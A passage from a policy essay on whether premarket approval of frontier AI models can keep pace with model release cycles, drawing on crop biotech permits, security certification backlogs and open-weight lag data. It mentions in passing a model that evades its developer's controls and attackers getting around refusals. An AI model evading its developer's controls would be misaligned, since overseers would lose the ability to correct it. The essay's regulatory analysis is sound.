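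Even so, an event can easily last longer than its review, whereas a variety often can't. If the EU had required a full review of two and a half to six years for each new variety, many would have been near the end of their commercial lives when they were approved, which is the problem critics predict for AI. The EU mostly avoids this because the permit covers the event, so a breeder can put an approved event into a new variety without repeating the full review.

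For AI, the speed of replacement therefore matters less than whether some part of a model stays the same from one release to the next, as an event does from one crop variety to the next. An event is a known stretch of DNA at a known place in the genome, and crossing normally leaves it intact. Nobody has shown that any part of a frontier model is that stable. Developers do build several releases on one underlying model, but the later training that distinguishes them can change what a model is able and willing to do, which is what a safety review examines.

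### Hard cases

The first difficulty in applying these lengths is that businesses go on using superseded models. When Google restricted the Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026, it said it wanted to keep enough capacity for "ongoing legacy workflows" as well as new applications. By then Gemini 2.5 Pro was 15 months old, and Google had a newer generation in every size. Companies stay with an old model because they have tested their software with it, and a replacement can break that software. OpenAI advises customers to compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch. An old model like this is no longer at the frontier or a main product, but it may still be handling insurance claims or writing code every day.

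A provider can also replace a model without changing its name. In May 2025 Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the previous version's name to it. That name contained the date 25 March, so customers who requested the March version got the May one. Google redirected the name again in June, to the final version, and retired the name in December.

Since 1 December 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from a newer generation and a cheaper line. It warned developers about several changes that could break their software. Google Cloud also offers model names that always point to the latest stable version, for customers who want automatic upgrades. On Anthropic's own API, requests to a retired model fail instead.

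Users notice these substitutions. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, one developer complained that the replacement was much worse at writing, especially humour. Another pointed out that Google had given 11 days' notice, when it normally gives at least two weeks for such models. A few forum posts can't show how much behaviour changed in general, but a safety test of the old model would not settle how the new one behaves. The name Gemini 2.5 Pro is still in service, but judged by its parameters, which is the only sensible measure for a safety reviewer, the model ended on 1 December.

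The opposite mistake is also possible, because one model can run with different amounts of computation for reasoning before it answers. Epoch's table lists GPT-5.5 at both a low and a very high setting under one index score. A test at the low setting might miss a capability that the same parameters have at the high one.

A cheaper model can also match an older leader within months. GPT-5 took the lead on the index in August 2025 with 150.00 points. In December, Google released Gemini 3 Flash, which scores 150.71, at a fraction of the price of larger models. The following April, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights, and it scores 151.41. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the three models are roughly equal on the index. By this measure, GPT-5's general capability was available in a cheap model four months after it took the lead, and in a model that nobody can withdraw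 after about eight and a half months. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January 2026.

GPT-5 leaves the API in December 2026, but its capabilities will remain available. A model's retirement date is therefore weak evidence of when a hazard ends. A regulator who looked only at models near the top of the index would also miss the point at which an ability once limited to one or two companies became available to anyone.

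### Which length matters for safety review

Time in service matters most for harm from use, because a model can be misused or cause a customer's system to fail for as long as anyone can access it. Almost 90% of GPT-5's time in the API comes after it lost the lead. If a review had found a serious fault two months after release, when GPT-5 was already "superseded" by Epoch's count, the finding would still have been useful for more than a year.

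A good objection to this is that restricting an older model prevents little harm once a stronger one is on the market, since anyone who wants to misuse one can use the newer one instead. On that view, a model adds most of its risk during its weeks at the frontier, so a review that finishes after those weeks comes too late to prevent most of it.

I think the objection is right about some harms and wrong about others, depending on safeguards. If the newer model refuses dangerous requests more reliably, an older model that is capable enough for the job becomes the easier target for attackers. Failures that don't involve attackers, such as a model deleting a customer's files or giving confident bad advice, depend on how many people use the model and for what, not on how it ranks against other models. The objection is strongest where an open-weight model of similar ability has few or no safeguards,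 because restricting the closed model then leaves the capability available.

How long a model stays at the frontier matters for the narrower purpose of finding out what it can do that no earlier model could. Regulators know least about a model at that stage, and other developers are likely to reach the same ability soon, so a warning that arrives after seven weeks could come too late to help anyone prepare. This is a reason to do some testing quickly, or to begin it before release, but the whole review doesn't have to fit into seven weeks.

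A reviewer can learn little about a model's danger from how long it stays its developer's main product, but a good deal about the developer's incentives. A company that replaces its best model every ten weeks loses a large part of that model's best earning period if it has to wait ten weeks for permission. Time as the main product is therefore the length to compare with the review time when asking whether developers will try to get around the rule.

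An open-weight model's service life has no end, so it can't guide the timing of a review. A developer that discovers a fault in a closed model can patch it, restrict it or switch it off, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do this to copies that people have already made. Evidence is therefore much less useful a week after an open-weight release than a week before.

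## When an approval is out of date by the time it is given

An approval can be out of date because a newer product has replaced the one it covers, or because the product is still in use but the evidence behind the approval no longer describes it. Critics of AI approval usually mean the first case. The second may be worse, because people go on trusting the approval.

A French scheme certified the security of Estonia's national identity cards in 2013, but by 2017 the evidence for that certification was out of date. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes what happened when researchers found ROCA, a flaw in the way the cards' chips generated encryption keys, which let attackers recover a private key. The Estonian government heard about it at the beginning of September 2017, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with the cards. Researchers now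 knew more than the evaluators had in 2013, though the cards had not been altered or replaced by newer ones.

The evidence about an AI model can go out of date in the same way, even if the model's parameters don't change. A customer may give the model abilities that nobody tested by connecting it to a web browser or letting it run code. Users may draw out a skill that it didn't show in the tests by prompting it better or paying for more computation per answer. Attackers may find a new way around its refusals. Faster decisions help only a little. GPT-5 will have been in OpenAI's API for 16 months by the end of its time there, so even if a regulator had approved it after a one-day review, the evidence would have been more than a year old by then.

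Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how often security products' certificates are out of date when issued. They matched more than 5,000 certificates under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, with the US government's database of known flaws. They found 362 certified products with at least one flaw. Of the flaws, 41% were already public at certification, and the rest became public later. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that were public beforehand, so its certificate was out of date on the day it was issued. The percentages are approximate because the matching relies on product names and version numbers, and it was right in 89% of the cases the researchers checked by hand.

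### Review time against model life

The table divides the length of a review by the life of the model, which is the obvious test for superseded products. It covers reviews of 30, 45 and 90 days, the lengths under discussion for short reviews of AI. It also includes the one year that EU practice would suggest without political deadlock, and the six years that crop companies report for an EU import permit. For the life of the model, it uses the median lead of 49 days and the 174 days that GPT-5.5 was in ChatGPT, from 23 April to 14 October 2026.

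| Length of review | Divided by a 49-day lead | Divided by 174 days in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 ÷ 49 = 0.61 | 30 ÷ 174 = 0.17 |
| 45 days | 45 ÷ 49 = 0.92 | 45 ÷ 174 = 0.26 |
| 90 days | 90 ÷ 49 = 1.8 | 90 ÷ 174 = 0.52 |
| 1 year | 365 ÷ 49 = 7.4 | 365 ÷ 174 = 2.1 |
| 6 years | 2,190 ÷ 49 = 45 | 2,190 ÷ 174 = 13 |

A figure above 1 means that the review lasts longer than the life it is compared with. A 45-day review takes nearly as long as a typical lead, and a 90-day review takes almost twice as long. Both fit within a service life of 174 days, which is short, since GPT-5.5 stays in the API for longer. A six-year review is far too long by either measure.

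Going by the 49-day column, a model held back for 90 days could never lead if its rivals went on sale while it waited, but it could if they had to wait too.

### When every model waits equally long

Suppose one developer finishes a model on 1 January and another finishes a better one 49 days later, on 19 February. With no review, the January model leads for 49 days. With a 90-day review for everyone, it comes out on 1 April and its rival on 20 May, so it still leads for 49 days. A review of any length leaves the lead unchanged if it is the same for both models, because it delays both releases equally.

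Review also leaves the public with weaker models, because the best one available always trails the best one any developer has finished by the length of the review. Epoch AI's index gives a rough measure of the gap. If the top score rises 15 points a year, slightly above Epoch's latest estimate of 14, a 30-day review puts the public 15 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 1.2 points, behind. That is less than the typical gain from one leading model to the next. The gap grows to 1.8 points with a 45-day review, 3.7 with a 90-day review and 15 with a one-year review. GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, released ten months apart, differ by 11 points, so with a one-year review the public in June 2026 would have been using models weaker than GPT-5.

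When the rule took effect, no new models would come out for the length of one review. After that, models would appear as often as before, but each would be late by the length of a review. Safety improvements would be delayed as much as capability improvements, which is a drawback if the waiting model resists misuse better than the one it will replace.

All this assumes that the agency can run overlapping reviews. The number of reviews in progress is the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the length of a review. With a new leading model every 49 days, the agency would be reviewing about two leading models at any time if reviews took 90 days, and about 45 if they took six years. It would also be reviewing all the models that never lead.

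### How approvals fall behind

Review shortens a model's lead when its rival escapes review. If the rival would have overtaken the model after 49 days, a 30-day review leaves the model 19 days in front, a 45-day review leaves it four, and a 90-day review leaves it none. In this case the 49-day column of the table is the right measure.

Uneven review times have a similar effect. If a model's review runs more than 49 days longer than its better successor's, the successor is approved first and the earlier model is already out of date when it is approved. EFSA's reviews of three Corteva maizes lasted between 21 and 32 months, a spread of about ten months. That much variation matters little for maize, but a regulator of frontier models would have to be far more consistent, and the predictability of its reviews might matter more than their average length.

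A developer may also withdraw a pending application when the model's successor is ready. Anthropic has released its Opus models at a median interval of 70 days. At that pace, a 90-day review would end 20 days after the successor was ready, and a developer that always withdrew the older model would never get a decision. A sensible developer would keep both applications going, but it might still withdraw the older one if applications took a lot of staff time or if the agency accepted only one from each company. The agency's work on the withdrawn application would then be wasted. A 45-day review would avoid this problem because the decision would arrive 25 days before the successor was ready.

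Queues do their damage gradually. Suppose that developers submit 12 models a year and the agency can finish 10. The backlog grows by two a year, so after five years ten models are waiting, which is a year's work:

(12 − 10) × 5 ÷ 10 = 1 year

A developer that applies at that point waits a year for its review to begin, even if the review itself takes five weeks. That wait grows by about ten weeks each year. As a result, the public frontier falls further behind every year, whereas it would trail by a fixed distance if all waits were equal.

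Raising capacity to 12 reviews a year would stop the backlog from growing, but a new application would still wait ten months while the agency reviewed the ten models ahead of it. At 14 reviews a year, the agency would need five more years to clear the backlog. In practice, developers would probably shorten the queue by withdrawing models that had fallen so far behind that approval was no longer worth having.

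### Common Criteria evaluations

Computer security products also change quickly, and governments have certified them for decades, so the record of that certification is a useful check on these models. Under Common Criteria, a vendor states what its product's security features do and chooses an assurance level from 1 to 7. It then pays an accredited laboratory to test the product, and a government body checks the laboratory's work. In the United States, that body is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) founded in 1997. Since July 2002, federal agencies have had to buy evaluated products for national security systems, such as those that hold classified information.

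This is a purchasing rule, and much weaker than premarket approval. Other customers can buy any version, so vendors go on selling new ones while a laboratory tests an old one. If the reasoning above is right, the certified versions should be behind the market, and they were. For *Information Assurance* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 24 agencies, 18 of which had bought evaluated products. Ten of the 18 said that the products on the official list were not the most current versions, and seven said that products they needed were missing from it.

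Laboratories measured an evaluation from the day they signed a contract to the end of testing, while vendors measured it from the day they decided to seek a certificate to the day they received it. The vendors' measure therefore included the time spent choosing a laboratory and writing the documentation. Laboratory officials told GAO that the documentation alone took an average of about six months.

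In FCW's *GAO*, a trade-press report on the audit, Daniel Kent of the network equipment company Cisco said that approval commonly took 10 to 18 months, that six should be the limit, and that products could be obsolete by the time they were approved. Shostack's blog post *Common Criteria* quotes Schaffer, a defender of the scheme, who cited laboratories' figures of four to six months for testing at level 2, which covers products such as firewalls. Adding six months for documentation gives 10 to 12 months, so she and Kent may have disagreed mainly about when to start counting.

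NIAP's own numbers imply that products stayed in evaluation longer. In February 2006 it had 142 products in evaluation, and five to seven more entered each month. If the total was steady, the average product stayed between 20 months (142 ÷ 7) and 28 months (142 ÷ 5). The total does seem to have been steady for a while, since slides on the Common Criteria portal give 140 products for that August. Some vendors may have let evaluations stall while their products remained on the list, which would inflate the estimate. The scheme's list, *Products and Protection Profiles in Evaluation*, still included a level 2 product from the software company BEA Systems in January 2009. Its entry begins with a date in June 2005.

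The number in evaluation had grown from about 20 in 2002, and NIAP was losing the people who could shorten the queue. About ten validators, who check the laboratories' work, left in fiscal year 2005. New validators needed 12 to 24 months of training, and the director told GAO that the job did not attract recent graduates. An AI agency would probably find hiring even harder, because it would compete with AI developers for the same people.

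Vendors could shorten the delay by starting evaluation early. GAO met one that had started before releasing its product. Helmut Kurth, who directed a laboratory at the testing company atsec, told FCW that testing could run in parallel with development and take as little as two to four weeks. His firm sells such tests, but his estimate fits the other evidence that much of the time was spent on preparation and waiting.

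### The queue for cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and manages the keys. To sell one to the US government, a vendor needs a certificate showing that the module meets a federal standard called FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests the module and sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with Canada's cyber security agency. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from a testing laboratory, estimates that only about 15 people work on the programme. Lawlor also estimates that a typical validation at the lowest security level takes about a year, including two to four months of testing.

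The queue was already long when the programme began moving to a new version of the standard, FIPS 140-3. In September 2020, atsec's *FIPS newsletter* reported a wait of about nine months and quoted the programme's explanation that the staff who reviewed modules were also helping to write the new requirements. The wait later grew to 647 days in October and 728 the following May, apparently in 2023 and 2024, according to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by the consultancy Corsec, which cites a monitor run by Amazon Web Services.

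In June 2024 the programme began issuing interim certificates. Laboratories still tested each module in full, but government staff reviewed the submission "only for completeness", in the words of NIST's *Caveats*, checking that it had all its parts without reassessing the laboratory's judgement. The certificate lasted two years instead of the usual five. A vendor could extend it to five by sending a follow-up report for full review, and the certificate stayed valid while staff reviewed the report, as MON810's permit has during its renewal. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) attributed "reduced assurance" to the less rigorous review. NIST put interim modules on the same active list as the others, so a buyer had to read the caveat to notice the difference.

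People in the industry disagree about whether this helped. In November 2024, atsec called the queue much improved and reported a plan for 24 reviews a month from January. In October 2025, Lawlor said the interim certificates had not significantly shortened the process. He counted 236 modules in the government's part of the process in late September 2025, and the programme had issued seven validations in August and September. Both could be right, because the interim certificates took modules out of the queue once but did not add reviewers or reduce new submissions. They also deferred some of the work, since every vendor that wanted to keep its certificate needed a follow-up review.

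Two modules from this period spent most of their time waiting for a reviewer. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a log kept by Janovsky and colleagues' project, an Amazon module entered the queue in May 2025 and reached the final stage 377 days later, after 329 days of waiting and 48 days of review and comments. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module records 250 days of waiting and 91 days of review and comments. Doubling the reviewers' speed would have saved the Amazon module less than a month, unless it also shortened the wait.

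NIST (2026) acknowledged in April that the programme had "struggled to keep pace" with the number of modules and with faster software releases. It is trying to automate parts of the process, many of which people still do by hand. On the project's website, NIST warns of a continuing backlog without automation and describes validation times as often incompatible with the industry's release cycles.

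The queue has shortened since then. In July 2026 the programme had 285 modules in active review, according to FedRAMP (2026), which authorises cloud services for US government use. By 30 November NIST's list had 181. Only 13 of the modules it named were still waiting for a reviewer, nine of them since late October or November. The other four, all from the memory-chip maker SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. About 50 modules were back with laboratories to answer reviewers' comments. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) announced that SafeLogic, a software company, had submitted one of its modules on 19 May. That module had reached the comment stage by 18 November, six months later.

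Part of the improvement may again come from less rigorous reviews rather than faster work. Lawlor reported in October 2025 that the programme would give some modules, such as software at the lowest security level, narrower reviews to end the queue by mid-2026. If so, vendors with simple modules benefit more than those with complicated ones.

NIST's list also contains four entries for BoringCrypto, an encryption module from Google. They are presumably different versions, and each is at a different point in the process. Google kept the older applications open when it submitted newer ones, as a developer would if it expected overlapping reviews to be useful.

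### What buyers did

A certificate can also expire because the standard has changed, even when the certified module has not. NIST scheduled every certificate under the old standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a "historical" list after 21 September 2026. From then on, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, agencies should use those modules only in existing systems.

In July, FedRAMP told cloud companies whose replacement modules were still awaiting certification that they could switch to another module that already had a new certificate, if one suited them. Otherwise, they could keep the old module, which had a historical certificate, or move early to the new one, which had no certificate. In either of those cases, they had to record an open vulnerability. FedRAMP said it "cannot and will not" help them decide.

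That refusal is understandable, because a newer version may fix problems in the certified one or contain a new mistake that nobody has looked for. An AI developer's customers would be in the same position if the approved model had weaker safeguards than a successor still awaiting approval. A regulator that allowed only the approved model would be making the choice for them.

Buyers under Common Criteria had less freedom. Agencies normally had to choose from the list of evaluated products, though policy let them put off compliance case by case, for example when no evaluated product had the most current technology. Agencies complained about old versions, but 15 of the 18 that bought evaluated products told GAO they had benefited, and ten agencies had bought them for systems where policy didn't require it. GAO did not verify the answers. But agencies had little reason to buy these products voluntarily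 unless they saw value in an older version with a certificate.

### What the delay buys

Defenders of review can reply that a delay is useful if somebody learns something from it. NIAP officials told GAO that nearly all evaluated products had software flaws, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Schaffer claimed that testing had removed exploitable flaws from 30% of products and added or extended security features in about 40%. She also said that every product evaluated had passed, so the benefit came from fixing products, not rejecting them.

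Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said that evaluation had improved how they developed products. This benefit can last even when the certified version is already old, because a vendor that learns to test its software better will apply the lesson to the next version.

These claims come mostly from people who ran the evaluations or paid for them. GAO criticised NIAP for not collecting data on the flaws that evaluations found, and noted that a vendor could avoid fixing a faulty feature by leaving it out of the evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues provide some independent evidence that products with higher assurance levels had less severe flaws (rank correlation −0.28), though not clearly fewer. More scrutiny may have caused this, but products at the higher levels may also differ in other ways, such as by being simpler.

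Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the review catches a serious fault that would otherwise reach the public, *H* the harm that catching it prevents, and *c* the benefit that the public loses for each day of waiting. A review of *L* days is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *c* × *L*

Suppose that each day of delay does 1 unit of harm and the fault would do 3,000. A 30-day review is then worthwhile if it catches such a fault in more than 1 model in 100. A one-year review would have to catch one in more than 12 models in 100. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows *p* or *H* for frontier models, which is Carpenter and Ezell's complaint about testing. But the formula does show that a defender of long reviews has to believe that the extra months catch many more faults than the first month did, or that the faults they catch are much worse.

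A delay is also useful only if it produces new information, as testing does. Reviewers learned nothing about the Amazon module in the 329 days before they opened its file. Testing comes before the queue, so by then the laboratory's results were about eleven months old. An AI agency could avoid most of this aging by having the developer rerun the automated tests when a reviewer is free.

The finding must also be able to change something, such as the decision or the product's design, and it must be more useful before release than after. Findings about open-weight models easily meet this last condition, because nobody can fix the copies already released. With a closed model, widespread use will reveal some faults faster than any laboratory would, so delaying release helps little unless the fault could do serious harm before anyone noticed it.

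The interim FIPS certificates could be used to quantify part of this. Vendors sold those modules after full laboratory testing but without the government's own review. Government staff then examined follow-up reports for the modules whose vendors wanted a longer certificate. The skipped review should have caught any fault found at that point. If NIST published a count of these faults, it would be a direct estimate of *p* for the step that caused most of the waiting.

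## Ways around a slow approval requirement

Premise 4 of the argument against approval is that developers and users will not wait. A developer can break the approval rule by selling an unapproved model, or avoid review lawfully, for example by calling a release a test version. It can also launch in a country that doesn't require approval, or use the model only inside the company. Users can switch to a model whose developer never applied for approval.

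A review is meant to check a product before it can do harm. Evasion defeats that purpose, and so does avoidance if the "test version" reaches as many people as an ordinary release. If the harm would fall on the model's users, launching elsewhere only delays the product for people at home. If the danger is that somebody will use the model to attack computers in other countries, a delay at home protects nobody. Internal use defeats a review aimed at dangers inside the company, such as theft of the parameters or a model that gets around its developer's controls, but not one aimed at misuse by the public, who can't reach the model.

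Neither the United States nor the EU requires premarket approval for frontier models, so there is no evasion to study there yet. The best evidence comes from crop regulation.

### Seeds that spread before approval

In June 2001 Indian regulators told Mahyco, Monsanto's Indian partner, to repeat field trials of its Bt cotton, which carries a bacterial gene that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms. That summer bollworms wiped out whole fields in the state of Gujarat but spared those planted with Navbharat 151, a variety from a local company, Navbharat Seeds. Mahyco's investigators tested some samples and found the Bt gene, according to Mother Jones' *Biotech's Black Market* (2002). Navbharat Seeds had never put its cotton through a biosafety review. BioSpectrum, an Indian trade magazine, reports that the company sold it for at least three seasons before the government approved any Bt cotton.

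On 18 October 2001, India's national committee for approving genetically modified crops ordered the Gujarat state government to uproot and burn the cotton, according to Frontline's *Waking up to GM cotton*. The government also filed criminal charges against the company's managing director. Estimates of the planted area start at several hundred hectares, and GMWatch's *Illegal Bt cotton in Gujarat, India* (2001) gives 10,000 to 13,000 acres (about 4,000 to 5,300 hectares).

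The order to burn the crop did not stop the illegal seed. CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a "cottage industry" in Gujarat that bred new illegal hybrids after the ban. In March 2002, five months after the order, the committee approved three of Mahyco's hybrids for three years. The political scientist Ronald Herring, who has studied illegal seeds in several countries, describes in *Stealth Seeds* (2007) how farmers and traders save, cross, repackage and sell them beyond the control of firms and states. He notes that the Indian approval came the day after a farmers' rally, and regards the approval as largely a fait accompli.

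Ramaswami, Pray and Lalitha (2012), in *The Spread of Illegal Transgenic Cotton Varieties in India*, studied the Gujarat plantings and concluded instead that enforcement was possible. They found that the illegal cotton had no obvious effects on biosafety, and they confirmed the seeds' popularity by estimating what farmers would pay for them. Perhaps the government could have enforced the rule but was unwilling to destroy a crop that farmers wanted.

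Faster approval would have removed only one of the reasons Indian farmers used illegal cotton seed. CASI's account cites high prices as well as bureaucratic obstacles, and illegal cotton remained a strong competitor after Mahyco's hybrids went on sale. Farmers have since taken up an unapproved cotton that tolerates herbicide. The government set up a committee to investigate it in 2018 but never published the findings, according to *India fails to weed out illegal herbicide tolerant cotton*. Down To Earth's *Silent spread* mentions the seizure of more than 700 packets in one state and a distributor that may not exist.

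A Brazilian court banned the cultivation of genetically modified crops in 1999, but farmers in the state of Rio Grande do Sul smuggled in soybeans that tolerate the herbicide glyphosate from neighbouring Argentina, where they were legal. Agência Brasil's *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (2003) cites government data that put the illegal crop at 6 million of the country's 49 million tons. Brazil grew soybeans on about 18 million hectares that season, so the illegal crop covered roughly 2.2 million hectares if its yields were average. Estimates of its share of Rio Grande do Sul's soybeans range from 70%, according to seed producers cited by the news agency IPS, to 80% in Dawn's *Brazil farmers make first legal GM soya planting*.

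The government gave way in stages. In March 2003 a presidential decree allowed farmers to sell the illegal harvest until 31 January 2004, after which the authorities would destroy what was left (Osava, *Sales Open for Illegal GM Soy*, 2003). Machado Meyer, a Brazilian law firm, says the decree exempted that one harvest from the biosafety law to prevent heavy losses. In September a second decree allowed planting for the coming season. Vice-President José Alencar, standing in for the president, delayed signing it for three days and acknowledged that it contradicted Brazilian law. It applied only to Rio Grande do Sul and the 2003/04 harvest, according to Agência Brasil's *Finally, vice president signs authorization for planting of genetically modified soybean crop* (2003). More decrees followed, and in 2005 Congress passed a new biosafety law. By 2013 only the United States grew more genetically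 modified crops than Brazil, according to IPS's *A Decade of Legal GM Soy in Brazil* (2013).

Evasion also hurt the Brazilian companies that obeyed the rule. Producers of certified, legal soybean seed had hoped to keep 19% of the local market, but their association's leader said the September decree would make them lose all of it. A developer that waited for approval while its rivals did not could also lose market share, especially if the government later forgave the rivals.

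Brazil's case is therefore a precedent for premise 4, but it has an important limit. Farmers there faced a court ban with no end date, which may push people to break the law more than a review of known length does.

Importing gives Europeans a lawful way around slow approval for growing genetically modified crops. The EU buys large amounts of genetically modified soybeans and maize from abroad as animal feed, while its farmers grow almost none apart from some MON 810 maize. The review of cultivation still serves its purpose of protecting European fields and wildlife, because the environmental risks of growing the crops fall on the exporting countries, though European growers lose the business.

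### Previews, partners and small updates

If an AI approval rule applied only to a "general release", a developer could avoid it by selling the model as a "preview", which paying customers can use for as much good or harm as a finished product. Google offered Gemini 3 Pro to developers as a preview from 18 November 2025. Epoch AI gives it 153.45 points on its index, against 150.00 for GPT-5, so it was one of the strongest models available. In 2026 Google moved its users to another preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google had no approval rule to avoid, and the label has an ordinary commercial use, since customers expect a preview to change or disappear at short notice.

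Developers also release some models only to selected partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, one of two models whose gains in hacking ability were among the largest the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen. This was cautious because it let defenders of important software use the model before attackers had anything like it. A partner release undermines review only if the list of partners grows to include most of the market.

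The legal definition of deployment can close both routes. According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two frontier AI laws passed in 2025, define deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A preview or a partner release would meet that definition. These laws require reports, not approval, but an approval law could use the same wording. An exemption for outside testers would need to limit their number, or developers could present a preview as a test.

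A developer can also reach a new level of capability in steps that are each too small to trigger a review. In Epoch's table from May 2026, OpenAI's main models score as follows:

| Model | Score | Change from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.71 | −0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.72 | +4.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.13 | +2.41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.22 | +2.09 |

If the law required a new review whenever a model scored at least five points above its predecessor, none of these releases would have needed one, although GPT-5.5 is more than eight points above GPT-5. If the law instead compared each model with the last one reviewed, GPT-5.4 would have needed a review. OpenAI did not plan its releases around such a rule, and the steps look like ordinary product development, so it would be hard to prove that a company had released models in small steps to avoid review.

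Kwon and Casper describe a similar problem in existing laws. A company assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day through February. By March the model's abilities may have changed a great deal, but the company decides which changes are substantial and may have judged each one minor.

### Late launches in the EU

Some companies have already delayed products in Europe or withheld them. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in 180 countries in May 2023, but not in the EU until 13 July, about nine weeks later, after questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. That is longer than the leading frontier model typically stays ahead today. European users went without Bard during that time, but the regulator said Google had made changes before the launch, including better user controls, so the delay somewhat changed the product they received.

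In 2024 Meta went further and said it would not release a version of its Llama model that handles images as well as text in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld the image models from people living in the EU and companies based there. This put European developers at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, who could still offer Europeans products built with those models. Since the parameters were available for download, the licence was the main barrier to a determined European developer.

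Both cases mainly involved privacy law, and neither involved an approval rule. A company may also blame regulation for a delay that has other causes. Still, the cases show that large developers will temporarily leave a rich market rather than break its law. If only one country adopted an approval rule, developers would probably launch late there more often than illegally.

The EU AI Act may partly limit this use of foreign systems. It applies to AI providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, as Pistillo (2025) explains in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. But a European regulator would find it hard to tell whether an unapproved foreign model had written a piece of software or a report.

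### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can get a lot of value from a model without releasing it, by using it to write code, run experiments or help train the next model. OpenAI's staff could use GPT-4 for six months before the public could, according to Pistillo, and Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before releasing them. Pistillo also cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones.

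A drug company can't make money from an unapproved drug by giving it to its own staff, so it loses nearly all of the drug's value during the wait. An AI developer loses less because it can use an unreleased model internally. Adding a 90-day review to the present two months of internal use would give the developer sole use of the model for about five months, and adding a one-year review would make that about 14 months. At Anthropic's median interval of 70 days between Opus models, a developer would finish five successors during a one-year review and could use each one to help build the next. Review would then widen the gap between the models developers have and those the public and most regulators have seen.

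Internal models can also be more dangerous than released ones. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which are meant to comply with any request. Companies may also let an internal model change code or start training runs, which no outside customer could do. A rule that begins at release doesn't cover these internal uses. Waiting for approval doesn't reduce the risks and may prolong them.

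Laws differ in how far they cover models that a company uses only internally. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and parameters on request. But its ban on deployment applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody, so Kwon and Casper find no means of enforcement against a company that keeps a powerful model for internal use. Officials would also have to know that the model existed before they could request this material. SB 53 and RAISE require large developers to send regulators a confidential quarterly summary of the risks of internal use. They also require a review of risk assessments before a company uses a model "extensively" for internal purposes, but don't define "extensively". RAISE also creates a register of developers, but not of their internal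 models.

The EU's position on internal use is less certain. The AI Act covers putting an AI system into service for the provider's "own use", and treats a general-purpose model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. The European Commission's guidelines list a model used for internal processes as an example of a model placed on the market. But the Act says a provider's duties shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for a product or service sold to others and don't affect anyone's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial successor seems essential to a product. Pistillo thinks the Act could plausibly cover internal use, but calls it an open question.

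An approval regime could cover internal use by requiring permission before training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, or before a model gets certain powers inside the company. That would make the rule harder to avoid, but more of the developer's work would have to wait for approval, so a slow regulator would do more damage.

### Open-weight models from outside the regime

Users may not need to wait for a model's approval if a company outside the regulator's reach has published the weights of a similar one. How soon this could happen depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

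Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months is an average over the days from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of simulated resamplings of the benchmark results. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was eight index points.

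AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* directly compared models' hacking abilities. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Figueiredo's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (2026) reports a similar estimate of five to seven months from Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking ability.

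Suppose a closed model is ready for release today and an equally capable open-weight model would follow *G* months later. If a review delays the closed model by *L* months, the closed model will be released *G* − *L* months before the open-weight model.

| Length of review | Open-weight models trail by 4 months | Open-weight models trail by 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | closed model first by 3 months | closed model first by 6 months |
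| 3 months | closed model first by 1 month | closed model first by 4 months |
| 6 months | open-weight model first by 2 months | closed model first by 1 month |
| 12 months | open-weight model first by 8 months | open-weight model first by 5 months |

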